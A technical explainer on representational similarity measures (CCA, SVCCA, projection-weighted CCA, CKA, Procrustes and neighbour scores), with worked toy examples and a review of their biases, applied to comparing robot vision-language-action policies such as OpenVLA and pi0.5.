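Both methods start with $n$ recorded frames, each with its instruction, and one layer from each policy. The activations form two matrices, $X$ with $n$ rows and $p_1$ columns, and $Y$ with $n$ rows and $p_2$ columns. Row $i$ of each matrix holds the activations for frame $i$. The columns of $X$ and $Y$ don't correspond, and their number can differ, for example 4,096 for OpenVLA and 1,024 for the expert of $\pi_{0.5}$. Everything below assumes that each column's mean has been subtracted, which removes any constant offset.

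A policy computes many vectors per frame. To get one row per frame, a researcher can average over token positions or use a single position. In a flow-matching policy, the researcher must also keep the step and the starting noise fixed, because the activations depend on both. Giving every token its own row would produce far more rows, but it works only if token positions match between the models. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats each image location in a convolutional network as a separate row when comparing two versions of the same layer. Locations in different layers have no natural correspondence, so there each image gives one row. Two policies that divide the camera image differently also lack matching positions, so a few hundred frames give only a few hundred rows.

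A toy case with four frames is enough to show how the scores behave. Suppose each model has two neurons, and each neuron's output over the four frames follows one of three patterns:

$$a=(1,1,-1,-1),\qquad b=(1,-1,1,-1),\qquad c=(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Let $a$ stand for the side of the table the object is on, $b$ for whether the gripper should close, and $c$ for whether a lamp is on. The three patterns are uncorrelated. A model with activations $(10a, b)$ has one neuron that varies strongly with the object's side and one that varies weakly with the gripper decision. A model with activations $(10a, c)$ lacks the gripper decision, and no linear probe can recover it. (A nonlinear layer could, because on these four frames $b$ happens to be the product of $a$ and $c$.)

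### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA finds a weight vector for each model so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible over the frames:

$$\rho_1=\max_{w,\,v}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xw,\;Yv).$$

A linear probe with weights $w$ outputs $Xw$, so CCA fits two probes to each other rather than to a measured quantity. It then finds another pair whose outputs correlate as strongly as possible while staying uncorrelated with those of earlier pairs, and repeats this until the narrower model has no directions left. This gives the canonical correlations $\rho_1\ge\rho_2\ge\dots$, each between 0 and 1.

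One matrix decomposition produces all of them at once. With $C_{XX}$ and $C_{YY}$ for the two covariance matrices and $C_{XY}$ for the covariance between the models, the correlation to maximise is

$$\frac{w^\top C_{XY}\,v}{\sqrt{w^\top C_{XX}\,w}\,\sqrt{v^\top C_{YY}\,v}}.$$

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, substitute $w=C_{XX}^{-1/2}u$ and $v=C_{YY}^{-1/2}t$, which turns it into

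$$\frac{u^\top M\,t}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert},\qquad M=C_{XX}^{-1/2}\,C_{XY}\,C_{YY}^{-1/2}.$$

The canonical correlations are the singular values of $M$. The substitution, known as whitening, rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. As a result, a direction that originally had half of the variance in a policy's activations counts as much as one that had almost none.

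To get a single score, researchers usually take the mean of the correlations or the mean of their squares. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists both as standard.

In the toy case, $(a,b)$ and $(10a,b)$ have canonical correlations of 1 and 1, because a weight of 0.1 on the larger neuron undoes the factor of 10. For $(10a,b)$ and $(10a,c)$, the correlations are 1 and 0, so their mean is 0.5. CCA detects the missing gripper signal even though that signal accounts for only about 1% of the variance.

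### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Counting every direction equally is a problem when many are noise. Raghu and colleagues describe a layer A with 50 dimensions and two layers, B and C, with 200 each. B and C both contain A's 50 directions exactly. B's other 150 directions are noise, while C's are useful. CCA returns the same correlations for A with B as for A with C, although A captures all the useful directions in B but only some of those in C.

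Their remedy, SVCCA, first uses a singular value decomposition to sort each layer's directions by variance. It keeps enough of the top directions to explain 99% of the variance, then runs CCA on them. In the example, the number of directions left would distinguish B from C if B's noise is small, but the averaged score still would not, because it divides by the size of the smaller layer. Raghu and colleagues found good evidence that trained networks rely on few directions. When they kept only the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest in a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier, accuracy stayed nearly the same.

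But a cut-off can also remove the signal someone cares about. In $(10a,b)$, the object's side accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, so the 99% rule drops the gripper neuron. SVCCA then compares $a$ with $a$, and gives $(10a,b)$ and $(10a,c)$ a score of 1. In the same paper's appendix, the rule is instead to keep 99% of the sum of the singular values. The singular values here are 20 and 2, so $a$ accounts for only 91% of the sum, $b$ stays in and the score falls to 0.5. Two groups could therefore both report using "SVCCA at 99%" on the same activations, but one would get a score of 1 and the other 0.5.

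Morcos and colleagues keep every direction and weight the mean instead. They had noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer during training and its final state kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. The directions that stabilised early stayed stable, and the others kept drifting, which suggests that the drifting ones were not needed for the task. Their projection-weighted CCA is

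$$\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j \big|\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\big|,$$

where $h_i$ is the pattern $Xw_i$ over the frames, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ over the frames. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of what the neurons do.

When Morcos and colleagues mixed a shared signal with growing amounts of unshared noise, the plain mean fell steeply while the weighted mean stayed nearly constant. They also trained classifiers, some on correct labels and others on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. By the weighted mean, the classifiers trained on correct labels were more alike in the later layers than the memorising ones. Unweighted CCA gave the same broad pattern but did not show that the classifiers trained on correct labels became more alike again in the last two layers.

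For $(10a,b)$ and $(10a,c)$ the weights are 20 and 2, so the score is $20/22\approx 0.91$. The score is asymmetric because the weights come from only one of the two models. Comparing $(10a,b)$ with $(a,c)$ gives 0.91 if the weights come from $(10a,b)$ and 0.5 if they come from $(a,c)$. A paper that reports projection-weighted CCA between OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ should therefore specify which policy supplied the weights.

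### Linear CKA

CKA doesn't match directions but compares the two models' matrices of similarity between frames. The dot product of two rows of $X$ measures how similar the model's activations are for those two frames. Collecting all the dot products gives an $n\times n$ matrix $K=XX^\top$, and the other model gives $L=YY^\top$. Both have one row and one column per frame, whatever the widths of the models. For the toy activations $(a,b)$, $(10a,b)$ and $(10a,c)$, in that order, the matrices are

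$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix}101&99&-99&-101\\99&101&-101&-99\\-99&-101&101&99\\-101&-99&99&101\end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix}101&99&-101&-99\\99&101&-99&-101\\-101&-99&101&99\\-99&-101&99&101\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last two are almost the same. In both, frames 1 and 2 are similar, frames 3 and 4 are similar, and the two pairs are nearly opposite.

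Linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a way to compare neural networks, treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

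Here $\langle K,L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula on the right gives the same number using dot products between neurons instead of between frames. With 300 frames, the left-hand version takes less computation, since $K$ has 90,000 entries while $Y^\top X$ has about 4 million for widths of 4,096 and 1,024. The right-hand version takes less computation with 100,000 frames.

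You can check the toy numbers with the right-hand formula. For $(a,b)$ and $(10a,b)$, the numerator is $40^2+4^2=1{,}616$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{32}\times\sqrt{160{,}016}\approx 2{,}263$. The score is therefore 0.714. For $(10a,b)$ and $(10a,c)$, the formula gives $160{,}000/160{,}016\approx 0.9999$.

| Score | $(a,b)$ and $(10a,b)$ | $(10a,b)$ and $(10a,c)$ |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1 | 0.5 |
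| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% of summed singular values | 1 | 0.5 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 1 | 0.91 |
| Linear CKA | 0.714 | 0.9999 |

CCA and CKA rank the two pairs in opposite order. The CKA score with $(10a,b)$ is nearly perfect for the model without the gripper decision but mediocre for $(a,b)$, even though $(a,b)$ contains exactly the same information as $(10a,b)$.

Kornblith and colleagues show where the disagreement comes from by writing both scores in terms of principal components. Let $u_i$ be the pattern over the frames of component $i$ in the first model and $\lambda_i$ its variance (up to a constant), and let $u'_j$ and $\lambda'_j$ be the same for the second model. With $p_1$ as the smaller width,

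$$\text{mean squared CCA}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2,\qquad
\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\,\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}.$$

CKA is CCA with each overlap multiplied by the variances of the two components. In $(10a,b)$, the object's side has 100 times the variance of the gripper decision. If both models share both signals at those sizes, the object's side contributes $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ times as much to the score.

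CKA also has a kernel version. It replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity between frames, most often the RBF kernel

$$k(x_i,x_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The kernel value is close to 1 for neighbouring frames and close to 0 for distant ones, so a small $\sigma$ emphasises which frames are close together. The kernel matrices must be centred before they are compared. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, and the RBF and linear versions gave similar results in most of their experiments.

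### Which differences should not count

CCA stays the same under any invertible linear map of either model's activations. Replacing $X$ with $XA$ mixes and stretches the columns but leaves the set of their linear combinations unchanged, and CCA depends only on that set. Linear CKA stays the same only under rotations (including reflections and reordering of neurons) and uniform scaling, so stretching one direction more than another changes the score. A rotation $U$ has no effect because $(XU)(XU)^\top=XUU^\top X^\top=XX^\top$, and a common scale factor cancels in the division.

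SVCCA falls between the two, because it has CCA's invariance only when the map doesn't change which directions the cut-off keeps. Projection-weighted CCA strictly has neither invariance. Its weights sum absolute values over individual neurons, so even a rotation can change the score.

The argument for CCA's wide invariance is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map of its input. If that layer multiplies its input $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves its output unchanged. Raghu and colleagues concluded that such a map makes no difference to the network and should not change the score. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) favors the same invariance on the basis of identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's outputs determine its internal representations. The survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025),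 *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, cites a proof that, for a broad class of classifiers and autoregressive models, the outputs determine the representations only up to a linear map. Two such models could make identical predictions and still have a CKA well below 1.

Kornblith and colleagues argue for the narrower invariance based on how networks learn. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, so stretching the input changes the trained network. They also found that image classifiers trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components. The relative variance along different directions is therefore reproducible across these networks, but CCA discards it.

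Another reason to prefer CKA's invariances for the residual stream of a policy built on Llama 2 is that they roughly match the changes that preserve the network's behaviour. Besides the rotations described earlier, scaling the whole stream by one factor can leave the outputs unchanged, since RMS normalisation divides by the activation's length. An uneven stretch changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, which the later weights generally cannot undo. This argument applies to the stream between layers. At the final layer of a model that outputs tokens, such as OpenVLA, the identifiability argument is stronger.

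*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that if two networks are equivalent up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, and the task is hard enough to require every neuron in the earlier layer, then the individual neurons of that layer also match, up to order and scale. Under those conditions, agreement under a loose measure implies agreement under a strict one, so the choice of measure matters less. The theorem probably doesn't cover robot policies, because it applies to layers that apply a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which a residual stream doesn't do, and its strongest form requires networks with no spare neurons.

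### More dimensions than frames

CCA's invariance has a serious practical cost. Kornblith and colleagues prove that once a model's width reaches the number of inputs, any score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps stops carrying information about that model. The proof is short. Let $X$ and $X'$ be the activations of two different models, both $n\times p$ with $p\ge n$ and with linearly independent rows. Some invertible matrix $A$ maps the $n$ rows of $X$ exactly onto the $n$ rows of $X'$, so that $XA=X'$. For any third model $Z$,

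$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(X',Z).$$

Since $X'$ was arbitrary, every model of that width gets the same score.

CCA gives a score of 1 if even one of the two layers being compared has more dimensions than there are frames, as *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) points out. For example, a weighted sum of the 4,096 dimensions in an OpenVLA layer can reproduce any centred pattern over 300 frames. The layer's canonical correlations with $\pi_{0.5}$ would therefore all be 1, as would its correlations with a matrix of random numbers.

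Adding a third neuron with a tiny output to each model in the toy case gives $(10a,\,b,\,0.001c)$ and $(10a,\,c,\,0.001b)$. After centring, four frames allow only three independent patterns, and both models now have all three. This small change raises the canonical correlations from 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 1, while CKA stays at 0.9999.

Having more frames than each layer has dimensions isn't enough either. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) shows that when the widths $p_1$ and $p_2$ are each below $n$ but together above it, the largest $p_1+p_2-n$ correlations equal 1 regardless of the data. With 5,000 frames, at least 120 of the 1,024 correlations between OpenVLA and the expert of $\pi_{0.5}$ would be 1. Neighbouring frames are so alike that 5,000 usefully different ones are hard to collect. SVCCA reduces the problem by shrinking both layers first, but with 200 directions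 per layer and 300 frames, at least 100 correlations still equal 1.

CKA has no such breakdown, although small samples inflate it too, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show.

### Testing the scores on networks with known layers

Nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, so researchers can only test a similarity score against controls they set up themselves. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) makes this point about the whole debate from CCA to CKA.

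Kornblith and colleagues ran a simple test. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. In an appendix, they repeated the test with ten translation transformers, each with 12 sublayers. The right-hand column below uses activations taken after each sublayer's output is added to the residual stream.

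| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9% | 75.9% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| CCA, mean squared | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| CCA, mean | 1.4% | 90.9% |

The results in the left-hand column helped a great deal to make CKA the usual choice. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes SVCCA as largely superseded for comparing networks with different random initialisations, because CKA finds the corresponding layers more reliably. However, VLAs are built on transformers, and in the transformer column ordinary CCA beats linear CKA by more than 20 percentage points. The 99.3% is therefore weak evidence of how well linear CKA works on a policy's residual stream. The transformer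 result still doesn't justify using CCA on a few hundred frames, because that test used 75,804 tokens as rows, which gave CCA plenty of data.

A test in the same appendix shows the difference in invariance. Each transformer sublayer multiplies its normalised input by a separate learned factor per neuron. CCA identified the right sublayer 87.8% of the time both before and after this multiplication, because rescaling neurons is an invertible linear map and such maps do not affect CCA. Linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. The learned factors differ between attention and feed-forward sublayers in a way that is consistent across networks, a difference CCA cannot detect.

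Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *ReSi*, using six tests to evaluate 24 scores on image, language and graph networks. No score was best overall. CKA ranked first on language models, eighth on image models and 11th on graph networks. One test used a correlation, ideally 1, to check whether similarity falls as layers get further apart. Projection-weighted CCA reached 1.00 on the language model BERT but 0.11 on an image network, while CKA reached 0.96 on BERT and 0.87 on the image network.

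Telling layers apart is also easier than telling whether two models behave alike. For BERT models that differed only in their random seed, Klabunde and colleagues found that CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with how closely the models' predictions agreed, and essentially none with how close their accuracies were. Neither study included a robot policy.

### An average over every possible readout

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give an interpretation that connects these scores to probes. Pick any target $z$, meaning one number per frame, such as whether the gripper should close. Fit a linear readout of $z$ to each model, with a penalty on the readout, and multiply the two outputs frame by frame and add up. If the penalty is on the size of the weights, the readouts are proportional to $Kz$ and $Lz$. Averaging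 over random targets with unit variance and no correlation between frames gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle Kz,\,Lz\rangle\big]=\operatorname{tr}(KL)=\langle K,L\rangle,$$

which is the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the same quantity for each model with itself gives the full score. If the penalty is instead on the size of the readout's output, the same steps lead to the mean squared CCA correlation (for models of equal width).

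CKA counts weak signals less because it penalizes large weights, and reading a weak signal at full strength takes large weights. In $(10a,b)$, reading out the gripper decision takes ten times the weight that reading out the object's side does. CCA's penalty is the same for both. Mixing the two penalties gives scores anywhere between CCA and CKA, and a group unsure which to trust could report several scores along that range.

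The average also includes every possible target, and most of these have nothing to do with moving an arm. Harvey and colleagues suggest fixing $z$ when there is a specific hypothesis to test, which makes the comparison depend on a shared external variable again. With $z=b$, the readout from $(10a,b)$ is proportional to $b$ and the readout from $(10a,c)$ is zero, so their agreement is zero even though the CKA of the two models is 0.9999.

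*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that CKA and related scores were never meant to establish that two systems work by the same mechanism. A high score supports the conclusion that the two sets of activations arrange the same frames similarly in the directions the score weights. For $(10a,b)$ and $(10a,c)$, CKA gives almost all its weight to which side of the table the object is on.

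## When a similarity score misleads

Two unrelated networks, one with 4,096 dimensions and the other with 1,024, can have a linear CKA of 0.85 when compared on 300 camera frames. Researchers have found several ways in which CKA, CCA and related scores can rate unrelated networks as similar or equivalent ones as different. Almost all of this work used image classifiers and language models, and robot data makes some of the problems worse.

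### Too few frames for the number of dimensions

The 0.85 comes from an approximation for matrices of independent random numbers, which Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, take from earlier statistical work. With $n$ frames and widths $p_1$ and $p_2$, it can be written as

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{p_1+n+1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{p_2+n+1}}.$$

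For two models with widths of 4,096 and 1,024, the chance score is 0.85 for 300 frames, 0.28 for 5,000 and 0.02 for 100,000. These figures assume that all directions vary equally. In real activations, a few directions hold most of the variance. For Gaussian data, the effective number of directions then replaces the width in the calculation. This number is $d_{\text{eff}}=(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$. With 50 effective directions in each model, the chance score for 300 frames drops to 0.14.

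The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two similarity matrices. A diagonal entry is the dot product of a frame's activation with itself, so it is positive in every network, and in high dimensions it is much larger than the other entries. Two unrelated matrices therefore agree along the diagonal. The debiased version of CKA sets the diagonal to zero and changes the centring to match. For $i\ne j$, the entry $a_{ij}$ becomes

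$$\tilde a_{ij}=a_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{\ell}a_{i\ell}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}a_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,\ell}a_{k\ell}.$$

The score is the same cosine as before, computed on the adjusted matrices. It ranges from −1 to 1, and unrelated networks score about 0.

Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with fMRI brain scans of people who had viewed the same 720 images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the scans were matched to the correct images than when they were shuffled. With MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, shuffling made no difference. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled scans and slightly positive for correctly matched fMRI. It also recovered a known pattern, in which early visual areas of the brain match early network layers best. Kornblith and colleagues had already added the debiasing correction to an updated version of their 2019 paper,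 but some later studies still used the ordinary formula.

### Wider and deeper models score higher

Kornblith and colleagues also found that the CKA between separately trained networks approaches 1 as the networks get wider. Wide networks may be more alike, but the score expected by chance also rises with width, so raw scores can't distinguish real similarity from chance.

Gröger and colleagues separate them with a method that works for any score. They shuffle the rows of one model's matrix, so that its activation for frame 12 is paired with the other model's activation for frame 207, for example, and compute the score again. In their experiments they do this 200 times. If $\tau$ is the value that about 95% of the shuffled scores stay below, the calibrated score is

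$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right).$$

A perfect match still scores 1, and anything within the range of chance scores 0. For CKA, the result closely matches the analytical correction.

Depth causes a similar problem when researchers search for the best-matching layers. Comparing the 32 layers of OpenVLA with the 18 layers of the action expert in $\pi_{0.5}$ gives 576 scores, and the highest partly reflects chance. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum of $M$ chance scores can exceed their mean by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$. To correct for this, they apply each shuffle to all layers at once, record the maximum score, and compare the reported maximum with the shuffled maxima. Calibrating each layer pair separately before taking the maximum is not enough, since that maximum still grew with the number of layers in their simulations.

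The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a well-known claim from 2024, says that networks converge on a shared representation as they become more capable. In a test of this claim across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, so width and depth had produced much of the apparent trend.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that reasoning about random matrices applies to trained networks, whose activations are highly structured. They propose that a wider network can store its features at angles closer to 90 degrees. Features then interfere less, so the similarity of two inputs depends more on which features they share. Their SAE dictionaries for 30 models fit this account. But the two explanations are compatible. The shuffles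 use real activations rather than random numbers, so they measure the chance score these networks produce, and the remaining correlation of 0.45 is consistent with wider models being more alike.

### A few inputs can decide the score

Very wide or deep image classifiers contain long runs of consecutive layers whose CKA with each other is close to 1 (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2021). *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these high scores to a small group of images, so the scores don't by themselves show that dozens of layers are redundant. The images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed.

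These images produced much longer activation vectors than the others and so determined the first principal component. When that component holds nearly all the variance in both layers, linear CKA reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\langle u_1,u'_1\rangle^2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u'_1$ are the patterns of the two first components over the images. Removing the 10% of images with the largest projections eliminated the block of high scores in all three networks examined, and in one of them 1% was enough. The same images explain why these layers scored low when compared across seeds, since each network had its own dominant group.

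Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far one input can move the score. Take a set of activations and a copy in which a single activation $x$ moves a long way in some direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{\tfrac1n\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}.$$

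For 300 frames, an $x$ of typical length and 25 effective directions, this limit is $5/299\approx0.017$, although the other 299 activations haven't moved relative to each other. The network's output may not change either, because the next layer computes the same result if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of the move.

Davari and colleagues also trained an image classifier to keep its outputs while its layer-by-layer CKA scores changed to a pattern they chose, in one case a Christmas tree. The classifier's accuracy was 85.9% initially, 85.5% after they raised the scores between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered them. Nobody trains robot policies this way, and Davari and colleagues concede that some of these changes may not occur in many applications. The blue and white backgrounds are evidence that similar changes do occur in ordinary training.

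In robot data, frames in which the gripper blocks the wrist camera could dominate in the same way. Recomputing the score without the 1% and then the 10% of frames with the largest projections on the first component would test for this. Scaling every activation to the same length also helps, but probably doesn't remove the problem completely. Nguyen and colleagues found that a cosine kernel, which ignores length, weakened the blocks but was still affected by the dominant images.

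### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Photographs that look alike tend to produce similar activations in the first layers of any network, trained or not. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) scrambled two copies of an image classifier by adding random noise to every weight. On 20 images, the first layers of the scrambled networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version.

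With so few images, small-sample bias may explain part of the 0.99. But the problem also appeared in a larger test on CIFAR-10, which compared 50 pairs of trained networks with 50 pairs of random ones. In the third and fourth blocks of layers, no trained pair had a CKA score significantly above those of the random pairs.

Their remedy is to compute a similarity matrix $K_0$ from the raw inputs and subtract as much of it as a regression can explain:

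$$K' = K-\frac{\langle K,K_0\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle}\,K_0.$$

They do the same for the other network, remove any negative eigenvalues and then compute CKA. On the 20 images, the scrambled pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72. On CIFAR-10, all 50 trained pairs could now be distinguished from random pairs in the third and fourth blocks. In later blocks, neither version could distinguish trained from random pairs.

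This correction is hard to apply to robot policies because their inputs include images, words and sometimes joint angles, and there is no obvious way to combine these into one $K_0$. It can also remove real similarity. The position of a bowl is visible in the pixels, so the correction could lower the similarity score of two policies that both represent that position well.

Untrained copies of both architectures are an easier baseline. If they score 0.6 on the same frames, a score of 0.65 for the trained policies is weak evidence that training made them alike. The baseline will often be well above zero. Yamins and Nayebi note that even untrained networks often predict brain activity substantially better than chance. For VLAs, another useful baseline is the similarity between the two vision-language models before robot training. If they were already as similar as the trained policies, the similarity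 does not come from learning to control a robot.

### The dataset changes the score

A similarity score describes two models on one set of inputs. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA for all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 datasets and then checked whether pairs that scored high on one dataset also scored high on another. The correlation between two datasets' scores averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The ranking of model pairs therefore mostly carries over from one dataset to another, though the scores themselves often change. Scores on aircraft photographs and medical images correlated least with scores on the other datasets.

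The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or size did. Rankings were most stable among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least stable between image-text models and supervised classifiers. The link between CKA and accuracy also depended on the dataset. Models with similar representations had similar accuracy on single-domain datasets, but many pairs of accurate models had low CKA on ImageNet.

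Similarity scores for the same two policies will probably differ between LIBERO suites. Two policies with similar vision encoders may score higher on LIBERO-Object than on LIBERO-Goal simply because the objects differ between LIBERO-Object tasks.

Similarity scores may be lower on rare inputs. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones. If the same is true of scenes, a score based on smooth demonstrations will overstate how alike two policies are in rarer scenes, such as those after a failed grasp. The study did not include robots, so this effect is not established for robot policies, but it is a reason to test frames from failed grasps separately.

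### Different scores give different answers

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes that a similarity score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to changes that don't (specificity).

One test of sensitivity was to delete principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. A change counted as detected once it exceeded the difference between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components were deleted, when the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had already fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Projection-weighted CCA detected it at about 55%, with the probe still at 75%. But it failed the specificity test, because it rated layer 7 of one BERT as further from layer 7 of another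 than from any other layer of the first.

They recommended an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. It rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over. If both matrices are centred and scaled to a total squared length of 1, the distance is

$$\min_{R}\lVert Y-XR\rVert_F^2=2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*,$$

where $R$ is a rotation or reflection and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. A narrower model can be padded with zeros here without harm, because the rotation decides which directions correspond. For the toy models $(10a,b)$ and $(10a,c)$, which differ in whether they contain the gripper decision, the distance is 0.02. For $(a,b)$ and $(10a,b)$, which contain the same information, it is 0.45. Procrustes is less dominated by large directions than CKA, but it ranks these two pairs in the same order.

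The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the difference in what the networks could do, for BERT models.

| What varied | What the networks were tested on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and seed | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Unusual sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
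| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes is always close to the best score, but none of the three measures is useful in the last two rows. Those rows are the most relevant to comparing robot policies, because they test whether similar activations on ordinary inputs predict similar behaviour on difficult ones.

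Later work weakened the case for Procrustes. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* reports that no measure was consistently best across several such tests, and the much larger ReSi benchmark led to the same conclusion. Gröger and colleagues found that Procrustes has a width bias similar to CKA's. In their data, the correlation between Procrustes similarity and model capability fell from 0.89 to 0.39 after calibration.

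Scores based on nearest neighbours held up better. For each input, the method finds the 10 most similar inputs in each model and calculates the fraction that appear in both lists. With $n$ inputs and $k$ neighbours, the chance score is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.03 for 300 frames, regardless of the representations' width. The neighbour score's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together but not on how far apart they are. A low CKA and a high neighbour score can therefore both be correct.

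### Thousands of frames, few independent samples

A robot's camera records many nearly identical frames per second, which undermines the corrections above. In an extreme case, two unrelated models, each with 1,024 equally variable dimensions, process 50 episodes of 100 frames, and all the frames within an episode are the same. Each model's matrix then has 5,000 rows but only 50 different ones.

The chance score is 0.95 for 50 frames and for the 5,000 rows made by repeating each frame 100 times, because repeating every row equally doesn't change CKA. Debiasing hardly helps, since it removes each frame's similarity to itself but not to its 99 copies. Shuffling single rows scatters the copies and lowers the shuffled score to about 0.01, which makes 0.95 look like overwhelming evidence that the models are alike. Shuffling whole episodes keeps the copies together, so that all 100 frames of episode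 3 in one model are paired with all 100 frames of episode 41 in the other. The shuffled score is then about 0.95 again, which shows that the original score is no higher than chance.

Real frames change gradually, so the error is smaller, but it has the same cause. Gröger and colleagues warn that shuffles of grouped samples need to keep the groups intact. Neighbour scores should likewise count only neighbours from other episodes, because in almost any network a frame's nearest neighbours will be the frames just before and after it.

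A second problem arises when each policy controls its own robot. The cameras soon record different scenes, so the rows of the two matrices no longer correspond. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, avoided this by guiding the arm along prerecorded trajectories when they compared training stages of $\pi_0$. They computed ordinary CKA separately for each scene from one frame every five steps, which allows at most 44 to 104 rows per score, all from the same episode.

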